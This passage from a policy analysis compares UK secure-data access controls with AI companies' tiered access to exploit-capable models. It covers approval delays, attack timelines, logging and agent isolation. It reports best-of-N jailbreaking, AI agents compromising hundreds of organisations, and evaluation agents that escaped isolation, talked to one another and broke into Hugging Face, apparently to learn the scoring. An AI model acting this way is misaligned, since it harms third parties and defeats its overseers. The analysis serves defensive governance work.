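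That matters little for most penetration tests. A panel would nearly always agree that a bank's test of its own website was worthwhile, so asking it every time would waste effort. The library is different because the exploit could harm people who never agreed to the work. A programme could therefore let the researcher study the library and confirm the flaw, but require a fresh decision before anyone writes a working exploit for software used far beyond the approved products. The reviewer would ask whether a working exploit is needed to get the flaw fixed, or whether a simple demonstration that crashes the program would be enough.

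This would bring back some of the delay the programme was meant to avoid, and at least one more person would know about an unfixed flaw. Those drawbacks seem acceptable if such cases are rare. If most of a team's discoveries were in shared code, the reviewer would again have to approve projects one at a time.

The public could still see, in general terms, what had been approved. The proposed UK criteria allow a project to omit details from publication if it gives a public reason. A security programme could similarly publish its purpose, methods and end date but keep its targets confidential until the flaws are fixed.

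## Approval time against the speed of attacks

Checking people and projects takes time, and so does making a new decision before someone writes a dangerous exploit. A four-month wait for wage records delays an economist's research but rarely harms anyone else. A security worker who waits that long for help with a new flaw may get it only after the attacks are over.

### How long approval takes

According to ONS figures, applications to its Secure Research Service took a median of 50 working days to get approval and a mean of 56 in the year to 30 September 2026, including the time researchers spent on their part of the process. After approval, researchers waited a median of 17 working days for the data and a mean of 33.

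Adding the two medians, 50 and 17 working days, doesn't necessarily give the median total wait, because a project with a typical wait at one stage may have a much longer or shorter wait at the other. Suppose three projects take 20, 50 and 80 days to get approval, and then 90, 10 and 17 days to get their data. The medians are again 50 and 17, which add up to 67, but the projects' total waits are 110, 60 and 97 days, so the median total is 97.

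The two ONS means add up to 89 working days, or about four months. This total is approximate because the two means may not cover exactly the same projects. UK Data Service's *Application turnaround times* gives a similar figure for another route to confidential data: three to four months for a well-prepared application that needs no changes. Many researchers in Welpton's survey believed that the process takes more than a year, and he urged data holders to publish the real times, as the ONS now does.

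Some health researchers wait more than a year for data. *The Road to Hell Winds on* (Taylor, Pagel and colleagues, 2026) describes LAUNCHES, a study of heart conditions present from birth that linked five national datasets. The team received its final dataset two and a half years after the study began. To reuse the data for a second study, CHAMPION, the same researchers had to start again. They waited a year and ten months for permission to use records their university already held, and another year and a half for the extra data. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and this is one team's account of unusually complicated projects.

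Anthropic aims to be much faster.

| Process | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| ONS, application to approval | Median 50 working days, mean 56 | Measured |
| ONS, approval to data | Median 17 working days, mean 33 | Measured |
| UK Data Service, application to data | 3 to 4 months | Estimate for a well-prepared application |
| LAUNCHES, start of study to final dataset | 2.5 years | One study |
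| Anthropic, Defense Access | 2 days | Target |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | 2 weeks | Target, with reviews running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Longer than Red Team Access | No target |

A target is weaker evidence of review speed than a measured time, particularly when the company admits that high demand is making it miss a target. But even if Red Team reviews took twice as long as planned, they would take about a quarter as long as the ONS process.

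### Where the time goes

ONS figures put the mean approval time at 56 working days, or 35 excluding the time an application is with the researchers. Researchers therefore account for about 21 working days on average, more than a third of the wait. Several reviewers may send queries at any stage, and the application can stall until the applicant replies.

During the ONS's part of the process, staff check that the application is complete and the project feasible, and a specialist centre assesses the ethics. The data owners must also agree, which can take several weeks, or longer if they have their own boards. Riskier projects may go to a further committee. After approval, staff create accounts and a project space and connect the datasets. The mean time for this last stage is almost twice the median, so a few projects must be waiting far longer than the rest.

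The LAUNCHES team sent 39 different documents to 11 regulators, many of them more than once, for a total of 133 submissions. Taylor and colleagues report that each regulator took between four and nine months to approve the study. Each approval of a minor change, such as adding a researcher, took one to four months. Across the two studies, three of the nine data extracts arrived with information missing, and the team waited 17 months for one of the corrections.

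An AI company avoids most of this delay because it approves kinds of work instead of individual projects, and because it owns the model and can share it without anyone else's consent. The exception is Specialized Access, where Anthropic shares the review with the US government.

Some delay remains after Anthropic approves access. On its business plans, an administrator usually has to turn on access for the right group of users. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days for the Mythos models.

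### How soon attackers use a flaw

Published figures on the speed of attacks differ enormously, mostly because they measure from and to different events. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) uses the security firm's own, broader catalogue. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset that combines ten sources. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports findings from the security firm CrowdStrike.

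| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Publication of a flaw to CISA listing, if within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Publication to first evidence of exploitation, for 495 flaws of any age | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Kutscher | Release of a fix to exploitation | Estimated mean of −7 days in 2025 |
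| *Certifying Ghosts* | Disclosure to first exploit, for 3,549 flaws paired with exploits | Median of 0 days in 2025 and 2026, down from 771 in 2018 |
| Lagonsin | Publication of exploit code to attack | 91% within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes |

The medians of 2 to 5 days and 80 days can both be right because Lbath and colleagues leave out any flaw that took more than 90 days to reach the CISA list, while VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only just started exploiting. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's data, 55 had been public for more than four years.

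Mandiant's mean is negative because attackers exploited some flaws before a fix existed, and a few very early attacks can lower a mean considerably. Some of the fall in the Zero Day Clock is probably an artefact of grouping flaws by the year they became public. Any exploit recorded so far for a 2025 flaw must have come early, whereas flaws from 2018 have had eight years for late exploits to appear. The dataset also draws on collections of published exploit code, which shows that an attack is possible but not that anyone has carried one out. CrowdStrike's 91% probably refers to flaws that the firm saw under attack, since attackers ignore much of the published code.

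Exploitation dates are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the dates for 3,756 flaws to their sources. In 2,401 cases the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and only 875 came from first-hand observation, mostly by decoy computers. Attackers must have started before the listing, sometimes years before, so medians based on catalogues make attackers look slower than they are.

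The share of flaws that attackers use by the day of publication is more useful for decisions about access than any of the medians. VulnCheck puts it at 23% for the first half of 2026, and Lbath and colleagues put it at 24 to 30% of their sample in each year. A defender who applies for access after hearing about one of these flaws is already late, even if approval takes two days. But a two-week approval could be quick enough for the 61% of flaws in VulnCheck's data that had no recorded exploitation until more than a month after publication.

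### Whether AI has made attacks faster

AI can speed up a single attack. Attackers can learn from a software fix which code was faulty, and Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview turned public fixes into working browser exploits within hours. Criminals also have tools for this. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google uncovered an AI framework built to analyse patches and generate exploits from them.

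Attackers sometimes don't even need a public fix to find a flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found it before the fix was public.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server used by schools and offices. The agents started with an empty workspace, wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into the first victim in less than four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They eventually reached 395 organisations, using a cheap open-weight model.

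The public records do not yet show that attacks are generally getting faster. Lbath and colleagues found no trend in the time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA, and public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026 than in earlier years. VulnCheck's figures are mixed. The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, but the share of flaws exploited by publication day also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

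Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. This is evidence of more attacks, not faster ones, and monthly disclosures doubled over the same eight months. The researchers say only that attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into exploits. Mandiant's figure of −7 days can't show whether AI has sped up attacks either, because Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

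Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up, or that attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale or in ways the catalogues capture. The case for quick access holds either way, because in 2022, when AI could hardly have been the cause, attackers were already using about a quarter of the flaws in that study by the day each flaw was published.

The spread of open-weight models is a stronger reason not to copy the ONS's timetable. One of them, GLM 5.3, was released four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had taken four months to approve each defender, as the ONS process does on average, the first defenders would have gained access just as attackers got a model nearly as good.

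Faster approval has limits, because defenders are often slow for other reasons. Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual breach study, reports that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43. A company that takes six weeks to install a fix won't be much safer if it gets AI access 12 days earlier, unless it also uses the model to install fixes faster.

### A flaw exploited on a Friday evening

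Suppose attackers start exploiting an unknown flaw in a hospital's file-transfer server at 18:00 on a Friday. At 20:00, a responder on the hospital's security team finds a strange program on the server and asks Claude what it does. The safeguards block the request because malware analysis is part of Defense Access, which the hospital doesn't have.

Anthropic wants one application per organisation, submitted by someone who administers its account, so the responder must first find that person. By 22:00 the administrator has looked up the hospital's registration number, confirmed its security controls and sent the form. If Anthropic meets its two-day target, the answer will arrive by 22:00 on Sunday, 52 hours after the attack began. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the target includes weekends. If weekends don't count, the hospital may not hear until Tuesday night, 100 hours after the attack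 began.

If the hospital had gotten Defense Access in October and put the responder on the access list, the analysis could start at 20:00. If the administrator had forgotten to add the responder, they could do it that evening without a new application, and the analysis could start at perhaps 21:00.

In the third version, the hospital has Defense Access and has already analysed the malware. At 23:00 the software's maker publishes a temporary workaround, and the responder wants to write an exploit to test whether it protects the server. Exploit development requires Red Team Access. At the target speed, the decision will come two weeks later, and it will probably be a refusal, because that tier is for teams whose main job is attacking systems.

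| Responder | When the model can help | Hours after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited in advance and on the access list | Friday, 20:00 | 2 |
| Employer accredited, responder added that evening | Friday, 21:00 | 3 |
| Not accredited | Sunday, 22:00, if Anthropic meets its target | 52 |
| Needs Red Team Access | 23:00 on the Friday two weeks later, if approved on target | 341 |

An attacker working at the pace of the print-server campaign could start from nothing at 18:00 and break into another hospital before 22:00. Only the first two of the four responders could have begun by then.

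The others still have options. The hospital can disconnect the server, which needs no AI and may be the safest choice anyway. It could also pay a testing firm that already has the higher tier and permission to work for clients. Or the responder could use an open-weight model. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) how it used the open model GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in by another company's AI agents. In *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictions on leading models hamper responders during incidents, and that organisations should reduce their dependence on those models. That seems sensible as a backup, though a hospital would struggle to set up its own model during an attack.

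### Admitting people and approving tasks

The hospital's 52-hour wait is a delay in admitting people. It happens once, and the hospital could have got it out of the way on a quiet day in October. A delay in approving each task comes back every time:

total waiting time = admission delay + (number of tasks × delay per task)

Suppose a security team has 100 tasks in a year. If admission takes 14 days and tasks need no approval, the team waits 14 days in total. If admission takes only 2 days but every task needs half a day of checking, it waits 52 days. The task checks also come at a worse time, because each one delays work the team wants to do now.

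Researchers seeking access to UK statistical data spend most of their waiting time on project approval. This suits an economist who spends three years on one project, but it would not work for an incident responder with a new incident every week. A trusted-access programme can therefore have a fairly slow, careful admission process if people complete it before an incident, but it needs to approve individual incident-response tasks almost instantly.

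Vulnerability research can tolerate more delay when no attack is under way. A day's review before someone writes an exploit for a widely used library would usually do little harm, but it carries some risk because other people may be looking at the same code. Lbath and colleagues describe a case in 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks. Attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

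### Ways to shorten the wait

Accrediting researchers before they need access is the way to shorten approval delays that has the best evidence. The UK Data Service tells applicants that they are likely to get data immediately after approval if they have already finished everything else, including training. The ONS lets researchers apply for their own accreditation while it considers their project, so the two waits overlap.

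Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the large US firms that got early access through Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix the ones reported to them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number exploited didn't change, so much of that fall reflects the larger number of disclosures. The study supports giving defenders a head start in finding flaws, but it didn't measure how well they respond to an attack already under way. Anthropic also chose the Glasswing firms, which may differ from the Chinese firms in other ways.

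Early accreditation requires the company to check many people who may never need access, and leaves more accounts for criminals to steal. If 10,000 people hold access and criminals take over 1 account in 1,000 each year, they will take over 10 accounts a year, including some that their owners never used. Access can also lapse unnoticed. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods for Defense Access, and will stop accepting the fixed keys that many programs use to connect to the model. A hospital that ignored the change could discover during an attack that it had lost access. A short test every few months would reveal the lapse.

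The interim lower tier that Anthropic grants during a longer review lets a testing firm start analysing malware within days, so the firm waits only for permission to write exploits. This adds almost no risk, since the firm could have had the lower tier anyway. It does not help with the blocked task, as the third version of the Friday case shows.

Portable credentials would save people from proving the same facts repeatedly. The best-known design is the GA4GH Passport, from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets technical standards for sharing genetic data. A passport carries digitally signed statements called visas. A university might sign one confirming that someone works there, and a data committee might sign another confirming that it has approved the person for a dataset. A system that holds data can check the signatures in seconds before granting or refusing access.

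Taylor and colleagues show how much repetition could be removed, especially when a study needs a separate amendment from every regulator to add one researcher. But most of the paperwork they describe concerned the project and the data, which a researcher passport wouldn't cover. A passport might help more in security, where the AI companies mainly check people and employers. At present, an approval from Anthropic doesn't carry over between two accounts at the same company. With a shared credential, a responder who needed access from Anthropic on a Friday night could skip the identity check if OpenAI had already verified them.

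The drawback of a shared credential is that if a careless issuer vouches for a criminal, every company that trusts the issuer admits the criminal. Companies also need to learn quickly when a credential is cancelled. If they recheck it once a day, an employee dismissed for misconduct at noon could keep using the model until the next morning. Each company should therefore still set its own limits and recheck credentials at every login for the most powerful tiers.

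Automated matching checks the request instead of the person. DUOS, developed at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, records the conditions on each dataset in standard codes, such as "diabetes research only" or "no commercial use". Researchers describe their studies with the same codes. The software compares the two and suggests a decision to the committee that controls the data.

For security work, an owner could record in a similar form which of their systems a tester may attack, by what methods and until what date. Software could then approve a matching request at once. This approach would work well for routine penetration tests, where the conditions are clear, but badly for research whose target nobody can name in advance. Approval would also rely on what the tester typed, unless the owner confirmed the permission separately.

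Automation can also slow unusual cases. Taylor and colleagues describe a third study, which didn't fit a new automated system at NHS England, the body that runs the health service. The team waited six months for a case officer, partly because of staff shortages. An AI company that automates the easy requests should keep enough reviewers for the rest, though this reduces the saving.

None of these would help a responder who needs a higher tier immediately. Hospitals have long handled a similar problem with medical records through a procedure often called "break the glass". A doctor who gives a reason can open a record that the system would normally withhold, and somebody reviews the decision later. An AI company could similarly unlock a higher tier for 24 hours, then review what the responder did.

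Emergency access to an exploit-capable model is more dangerous than emergency access to a medical record. A doctor who abuses the override sees one patient's file, and the hospital knows who did it. Someone who abuses emergency access to the model can leave with a working exploit, which a later review can't take back. Criminals would also learn to claim emergencies. Suppose 200 organisations use the override in a year, and in 2 cases the person asking is an attacker with a stolen account. The company has then helped 198 real defenders and given 2 criminals the means to attack. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what those criminals attack.

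The company could reduce the risk of misuse by offering the override only to organisations that already have Defense Access, and only to people they named in advance. Requiring a second named person to confirm the emergency by telephone would stop someone who had stolen one account. The company would need staff on call at night and at weekends to watch the sessions and cut off any that looked suspicious. With those conditions, emergency access looks worthwhile for testing a workaround on the organisation's own servers. It is much harder to justify for a stranger, because a later review might never identify them.

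## Safe settings: secure rooms, remote models and logged use

An approved economist works with wage records on the facility's own computers, in person or over a secure connection. Green and Ritchie's questions about a setting include whether the IT prevents unauthorised use and whether anyone is likely to notice an authorised user's mistakes.

### Inside a trusted research environment

According to ADR UK, which promotes research on government records, researchers can visit a trusted research environment, connect to one from an organisation with an approved link, or use a SafePod at a university. A SafePod is a small prefabricated room with a controlled door, a camera and a screen connected to the environment. To use the secure environment in Northern Ireland, researchers also need a certificate from AccessNI, which checks criminal records.

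People who connect from elsewhere normally use a remote desktop. Their keystrokes travel to the facility's server, which does the work and sends back only a picture of the screen. An economist can analyse records on 5,000 firms this way without storing any of them on their own computer. The session usually has no open internet connection or email, and the user can't copy text or files out of it. If the economist needs a table of exchange rates, staff check the file and bring it in.

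The environment also logs who connected, when, and often which files they opened. These logs are most useful against slow misuse. Hafner and colleagues describe a case in which researchers spent months downloading a dataset piece by piece. Those researchers would have been easier to catch if someone had added up their downloads.

The UK Statistics Authority's proposed criteria would allow access only to people physically in the UK. Facilities would have to detect and block attempts from abroad, including those that use a virtual private network (VPN) to hide the user's location. A remote desktop works the same way abroad as in the UK, so the rule adds little technical protection by itself. Its main benefits are probably that UK police can reach the user and staff can treat any foreign login as suspicious.

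| Measure | Mistake it prevents | Attack it hinders | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Working where strangers can see the screen | Photographing records, using a colleague's login | Facts that the user remembers |
| Remote desktop without copying | Losing a laptop with the data on it | Taking the whole dataset | Recordings of the screen, outside a secure room |
| No open internet connection | Pasting records into an online tool | Sending records to an outside server | Records hidden in the results |
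| Activity logs | Repeated small breaches of the rules | Slow extraction, if someone reads the logs | One quick theft |
| UK-only access | Logging in on holiday | Using a stolen password from abroad | An attacker who controls a computer in the UK |

### A model that stays on the company's servers

People who use a commercial AI model also work remotely. They send prompts to the company's servers and get replies, but they never receive the model's parameters.

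Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call prompt-only access black-box access. They write about outside evaluators, some of whom need white-box access, which includes the model's parameters and training data. Deeper access allows more rigorous evaluation but increases the security risks. Two of the seven risks they list, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended, apply even to someone who can only send prompts.

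A trusted research environment holds an economist's results until they have been checked, but a remotely hosted model's reply reaches the user's own computer within seconds. If the reply contains a working exploit, the user can keep it. Remote hosting therefore protects the model from theft but doesn't contain its output. The companies try to compensate with controls on who can log in and on the computers that receive the replies.

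### Logins, keys, devices and networks

Anthropic requires more of these controls in its higher access tiers.

| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | From 15 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts on the company's own domain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation-controlled devices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on outbound connections | No | Yes | Yes |
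| Single sign-on, and malware protection on managed devices | No | No | Yes |

A phishing website can ask for an ordinary login code and pass it to the real site within seconds. A passkey or hardware security key signs a message tied to the real site's address, so the fake site gets nothing it can use. OpenAI set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for individuals using its most permissive security models to have this protection. Organisations can instead attest that their own single sign-on system provides it.

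Programs usually identify themselves to a model with an API key, a long string of characters that anyone can copy. Developers sometimes leave keys in shared code by accident. A key stolen at a random point in its lifetime will keep working, on average, for half that lifetime. That is about six months for a key that lasts a year, three and a half days for one that lasts a week, and 30 minutes for one that lasts an hour.

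Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes a replacement for fixed keys. A program proves its identity through a system it already uses, such as its cloud provider, and receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions. An intruder who controls the program's computer could still request new credentials, but a credential copied from an old file would no longer work. Anthropic's rules for its two higher tiers are inconsistent about whether keys are allowed. The application requirements allow keys that last up to seven days, while the set-up instructions for its developer console require administrators to turn keys off.

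An organisation that controls its testers' laptops can encrypt them, record how they are used and wipe them after a theft. If a computer can connect only to approved addresses, a tester who mistypes a client's address will get an error message instead of attacking a stranger's server.

But the organisation writes the list itself and attests to Anthropic that the controls exist, so a dishonest organisation could permit any address. UK data facilities must provide evidence of their security and, under the proposed criteria, agree to audits. An AI company could ask for something similar from its few Specialized Access customers, but auditing every small firm with Defense Access would cost more than it was worth.

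None of Anthropic's listed controls requires users to stay in one country, but its reviewers consider the legal environment an applicant works in, including the risk that someone could compel access. A rule like the UK's would be awkward for penetration testers, who visit clients abroad and routinely use VPNs. It might suit tests of one country's power grid, where the testers, the owner and the equipment are all in that country.

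### Who keeps the logs

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring prompts and replies for Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days. The rule applied even to business customers with zero-data-retention arrangements, under which an AI company does not keep content after processing a request.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. A filter that examines each request separately without storing it can't detect this pattern, but a log would show 300 nearly identical requests from one account.

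Larger operations can be just as hard to recognise from single requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Security firms have good reason to object to having their prompts retained, because the prompts contain other people's secrets. A tester may paste in a client's source code, a map of its network and proof that a flaw works. Logs in a statistical facility cause much less conflict, since the agency already has the records and the economist risks exposing little more than an unpublished idea.

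If a testing firm examined one new flaw a day, a 30-day log would cover 30 flaws. If clients took a median of 43 days to install fixes, as in the Verizon figures that Tenable cites, more than half of the flaws would still be open when Anthropic deleted their entries. Anyone who stole the log would have a list of ways into the clients' systems, possibly with working exploits.

Anthropic limits this risk by preventing all staff from reading retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see content in some circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. But the Cyber Verification Program requires human review of safety flags by default, and legitimate exploit development closely resembles what the flags are meant to catch. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic can keep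 flagged content for up to two years. Details of a client's most dangerous flaws may therefore be among the material Anthropic keeps longest.

The same article reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

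OpenAI kept zero data retention and, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a suspected problem, unless the customer chooses to share more for an appeal.

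Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's software analyses them. The system entered public beta in November. According to Pogorelec, the system's alerts contain no prompts or replies, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review the conversations.

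Under this arrangement, a thief would have to break into each testing firm separately instead of finding everyone's flaws in one place. But the AI company's software still has to read the logs, wherever they are stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise about what employees can see does not cover what the company's systems can see. It also notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design when the two announced their plans.

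Anthropic's system sends its alerts directly to the customer. This works well if someone has stolen a bank's account with Anthropic, because the bank's security team will want to stop the thief. It would be useless if the customer were a criminal group posing as a testing firm. The group would only learn that its attack had attracted attention. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also gets a signal it can use to decide whether to act. For exploit development, the AI company should receive at least such a signal.

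Some organisations have an exemption that lets them use the Cyber Verification Program with zero data retention, but Anthropic's wording covers only internal use. A bank with the exemption could test its own website without leaving a log at Anthropic. The exemption apparently would not cover a testing firm's work for clients, even though the firm has more of other organisations' secrets to protect.

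One solution would be to keep the full logs with the testing firm, send OpenAI-style signals to the AI company, and let an independent reviewer open the relevant entries after a serious alert. The firm should not be able to delete or alter the logs before then. Clients would have to agree to the reviewer in advance, and some would refuse.

### Security work in an isolated workspace

An AI company or sponsor could copy the trusted research environment more closely by putting the model, the tools and the software under test in a workspace with no outside connection. An exploit would then stay inside until someone approved its release.

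A secure setting would suit source-code review. A researcher looking for flaws like those in V8 needs the code, a way to run it and the model, all of which could be inside. The setting would also suit tests on a replica. A bank could load a copy of its customer website, with invented accounts, and let testers attack it without endangering anyone's money. But a replica may lack the mistakes that matter, such as a forgotten administrator account or a hastily changed firewall rule.

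Incident response only partly fits. The hospital responder could examine the strange program in isolation, which is safer than running it on the hospital's network. But some malware does nothing until it contacts its operator, and the responder also has to see what the intruder is doing on the real servers. Live penetration tests don't fit at all, because they test whether the real system can withstand an attack.

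For live tests, a workspace could allow connections only to addresses the client has authorised, and only on the agreed dates. This would automatically enforce part of the test's scope, but not all of it. If a tester broke into the bank's website and moved from there to the payment system, the traffic from the workspace would still go to a permitted address.

Isolation also takes time and money to set up, and clients may not want to load their source code into someone else's system. Isolation seems most worthwhile for writing exploits against widely used software, where a leak could hurt thousands of organisations and the researcher rarely needs a live target. For everyday defensive work, logged access from a well-managed laptop is probably enough.

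### Agents as users

Companies increasingly use an AI agent, rather than a person, to read a model's replies and decide what to do next. The agent can run commands, read the results and carry on for hours, and it doesn't clearly fit under any of the Five Safes.

Green and Ritchie think it is useful to debate whether AI belongs under people, settings or outputs, because the debate makes everyone examine what the categories mean. Jefferson and colleagues, whose review they cite, put new ethical problems under projects, training for users and staff under people, and technical limits on disclosure under outputs. Green and Ritchie also accept that autonomous systems might one day need their own category.

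Like a person, an agent chooses its next step and can make mistakes or take shortcuts. But the checks on people mostly depend on accountability, and an agent can't lose a career or go to prison. Treating a trained model as an output makes sense when the worry is that it may reveal the records it learned from, but a working agent can do damage before it produces any result to check.

The UK Statistics Authority's proposed criteria include AI-enabled methods among the tools that a facility's infrastructure may support, which in effect places them under safe settings. A security agent also fits best there, provided that a named person is responsible for it. The agent should have its own short-lived credentials, so that the logs distinguish its actions from that person's, and it should have access only to the systems the job requires. The people who design the setting should still expect the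 agent to test the setting's limits, as an untrustworthy user would.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that many had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Anthropic has also reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

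A trusted research environment is easier to secure than a server running exploit-capable AI. Few economists know how to break out of a locked-down server or would spend a week trying. An exploit-capable agent has the skills to do it, and a company may run thousands of copies. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the agents can communicate, one that gets out may be able to free the rest.

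A workspace for exploit-capable AI agents needs monitoring that runs outside it, where the agents can't switch it off, and staff who can cut the connection quickly. For the most dangerous work, the operator should also keep the workspace on physically separate machines, because an exploit-capable model is good at breaking software barriers.

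## Safe outputs: checking results that must leave

Isolation contains a dangerous result, but most research is useful only if some results are released. An economist has to publish tables, and a security researcher has to report a flaw before anyone can repair it. Statistical agencies use output checking to remove confidential details from results, but the recipient of a report about a software flaw usually needs those details.

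### How a table leaves the facility

Suppose the economist has finished comparing wages at exporting and non-exporting firms. The tables are in a project folder inside the trusted research environment, and the economist submits a form requesting their release. A trained checker reads each table and clears it, asks for a change such as merging two small categories, or refuses it. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* describes a platform for research on English patients' records where two trained people check every result independently.

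*The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) sets out the problems that checkers look for. The simplest is a figure that covers too few people or firms. If a turnover total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own turnover to learn the other's. Textbooks therefore set the minimum at three, but most organisations use five or ten to leave a margin for error. A larger group can still be unsafe if one member dominates it. If a county has 15 steel firms and one makes 95% of the steel, the county's total is a good estimate of that firm's output. Dominance is easy to miss because nothing in the table reveals it.

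Two harmless tables can also give away a secret when someone compares them. Suppose the economist publishes the total turnover of 12 firms, £48 million, and later repeats the calculation without a firm that had changed its accounting year. The remaining 11 firms have a turnover of £41 million. Both totals pass a threshold of 10, but anyone who knows which firm the economist left out can work out its turnover:

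£48 million − £41 million = £7 million

The checker could refuse the second total, or round both to the nearest £10 million. Rounding would give published figures of £50 million and £40 million, from which a reader could conclude only that the missing firm's turnover was between zero and £20 million. Neither remedy helps if the checker doesn't know about the first table, which may have left the facility a year earlier as part of someone else's project.

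### Thresholds and judgement

Under a rules-based system, the threshold is a hard limit. If it is 10, a figure based on 9 firms cannot be released. Ritchie and Elliot, in *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Output Statistical Disclosure Control In Remote Access Environments*, count certainty among its main advantages. But a limit strict enough to be safe also blocks useful results that would not have identified anyone.

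In a principles-based system, the threshold is a rule of thumb. The researcher can ask for an exception if the result is safe, the detail matters to the research and such requests are rare. The checker can also be stricter than the rule, for example when patients with an unusual disease would be easy to recognise. Because exceptions are possible, an agency can set a high threshold without losing important findings. In a 2022 bulletin, the ONS told researchers that its checks remained principles-based, but that it would want more justification for exceptions.

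Checkers cannot prove that a table will never identify anyone, because there is always another scenario to rule out. Ritchie's guide therefore recommends assuming that a result is safe, then looking for a plausible chain of events that would lead to a breach. For the 12 firms, the chain is short because both totals are public and a competitor knows which firm is missing. If a breach would require an attacker who already knows almost everything in the table, the checker can approve the table.

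This method depends on honest researchers. The guide assumes that problems come from mistakes or poor statistics, and doesn't try to catch someone who deliberately hides confidential records in falsified results. Its reasons are that checkers probably couldn't detect this and that the checks on people should have kept such a person out.

### Delays, errors and automatic checks

Most output checking is routine. According to the guide, about 90% of requests need no special skill to check, 9% need some judgement, and 1% involve a new kind of statistic. Even so, DARE UK's *SACRO* describes the usual two expert checkers as a significant expense and a possible bottleneck.

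The ONS once told researchers to allow five working days for an output clearance request, with the count starting again after every query. It later asked for at least ten days, and reported that clearance was taking closer to 15 on average. These figures come from two old bulletins, and the ONS's current quarterly figures cover project approval and data supply but not output clearance. According to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*, the ONS has since replaced several levels of clearance with one, because requests had become more numerous and more complex.

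Good figures on errors are harder to find, partly because experts have no agreed measure of what makes a result disclosive. Facilities also differ in how they treat similar results, which is one of the problems that SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) set out to reduce.

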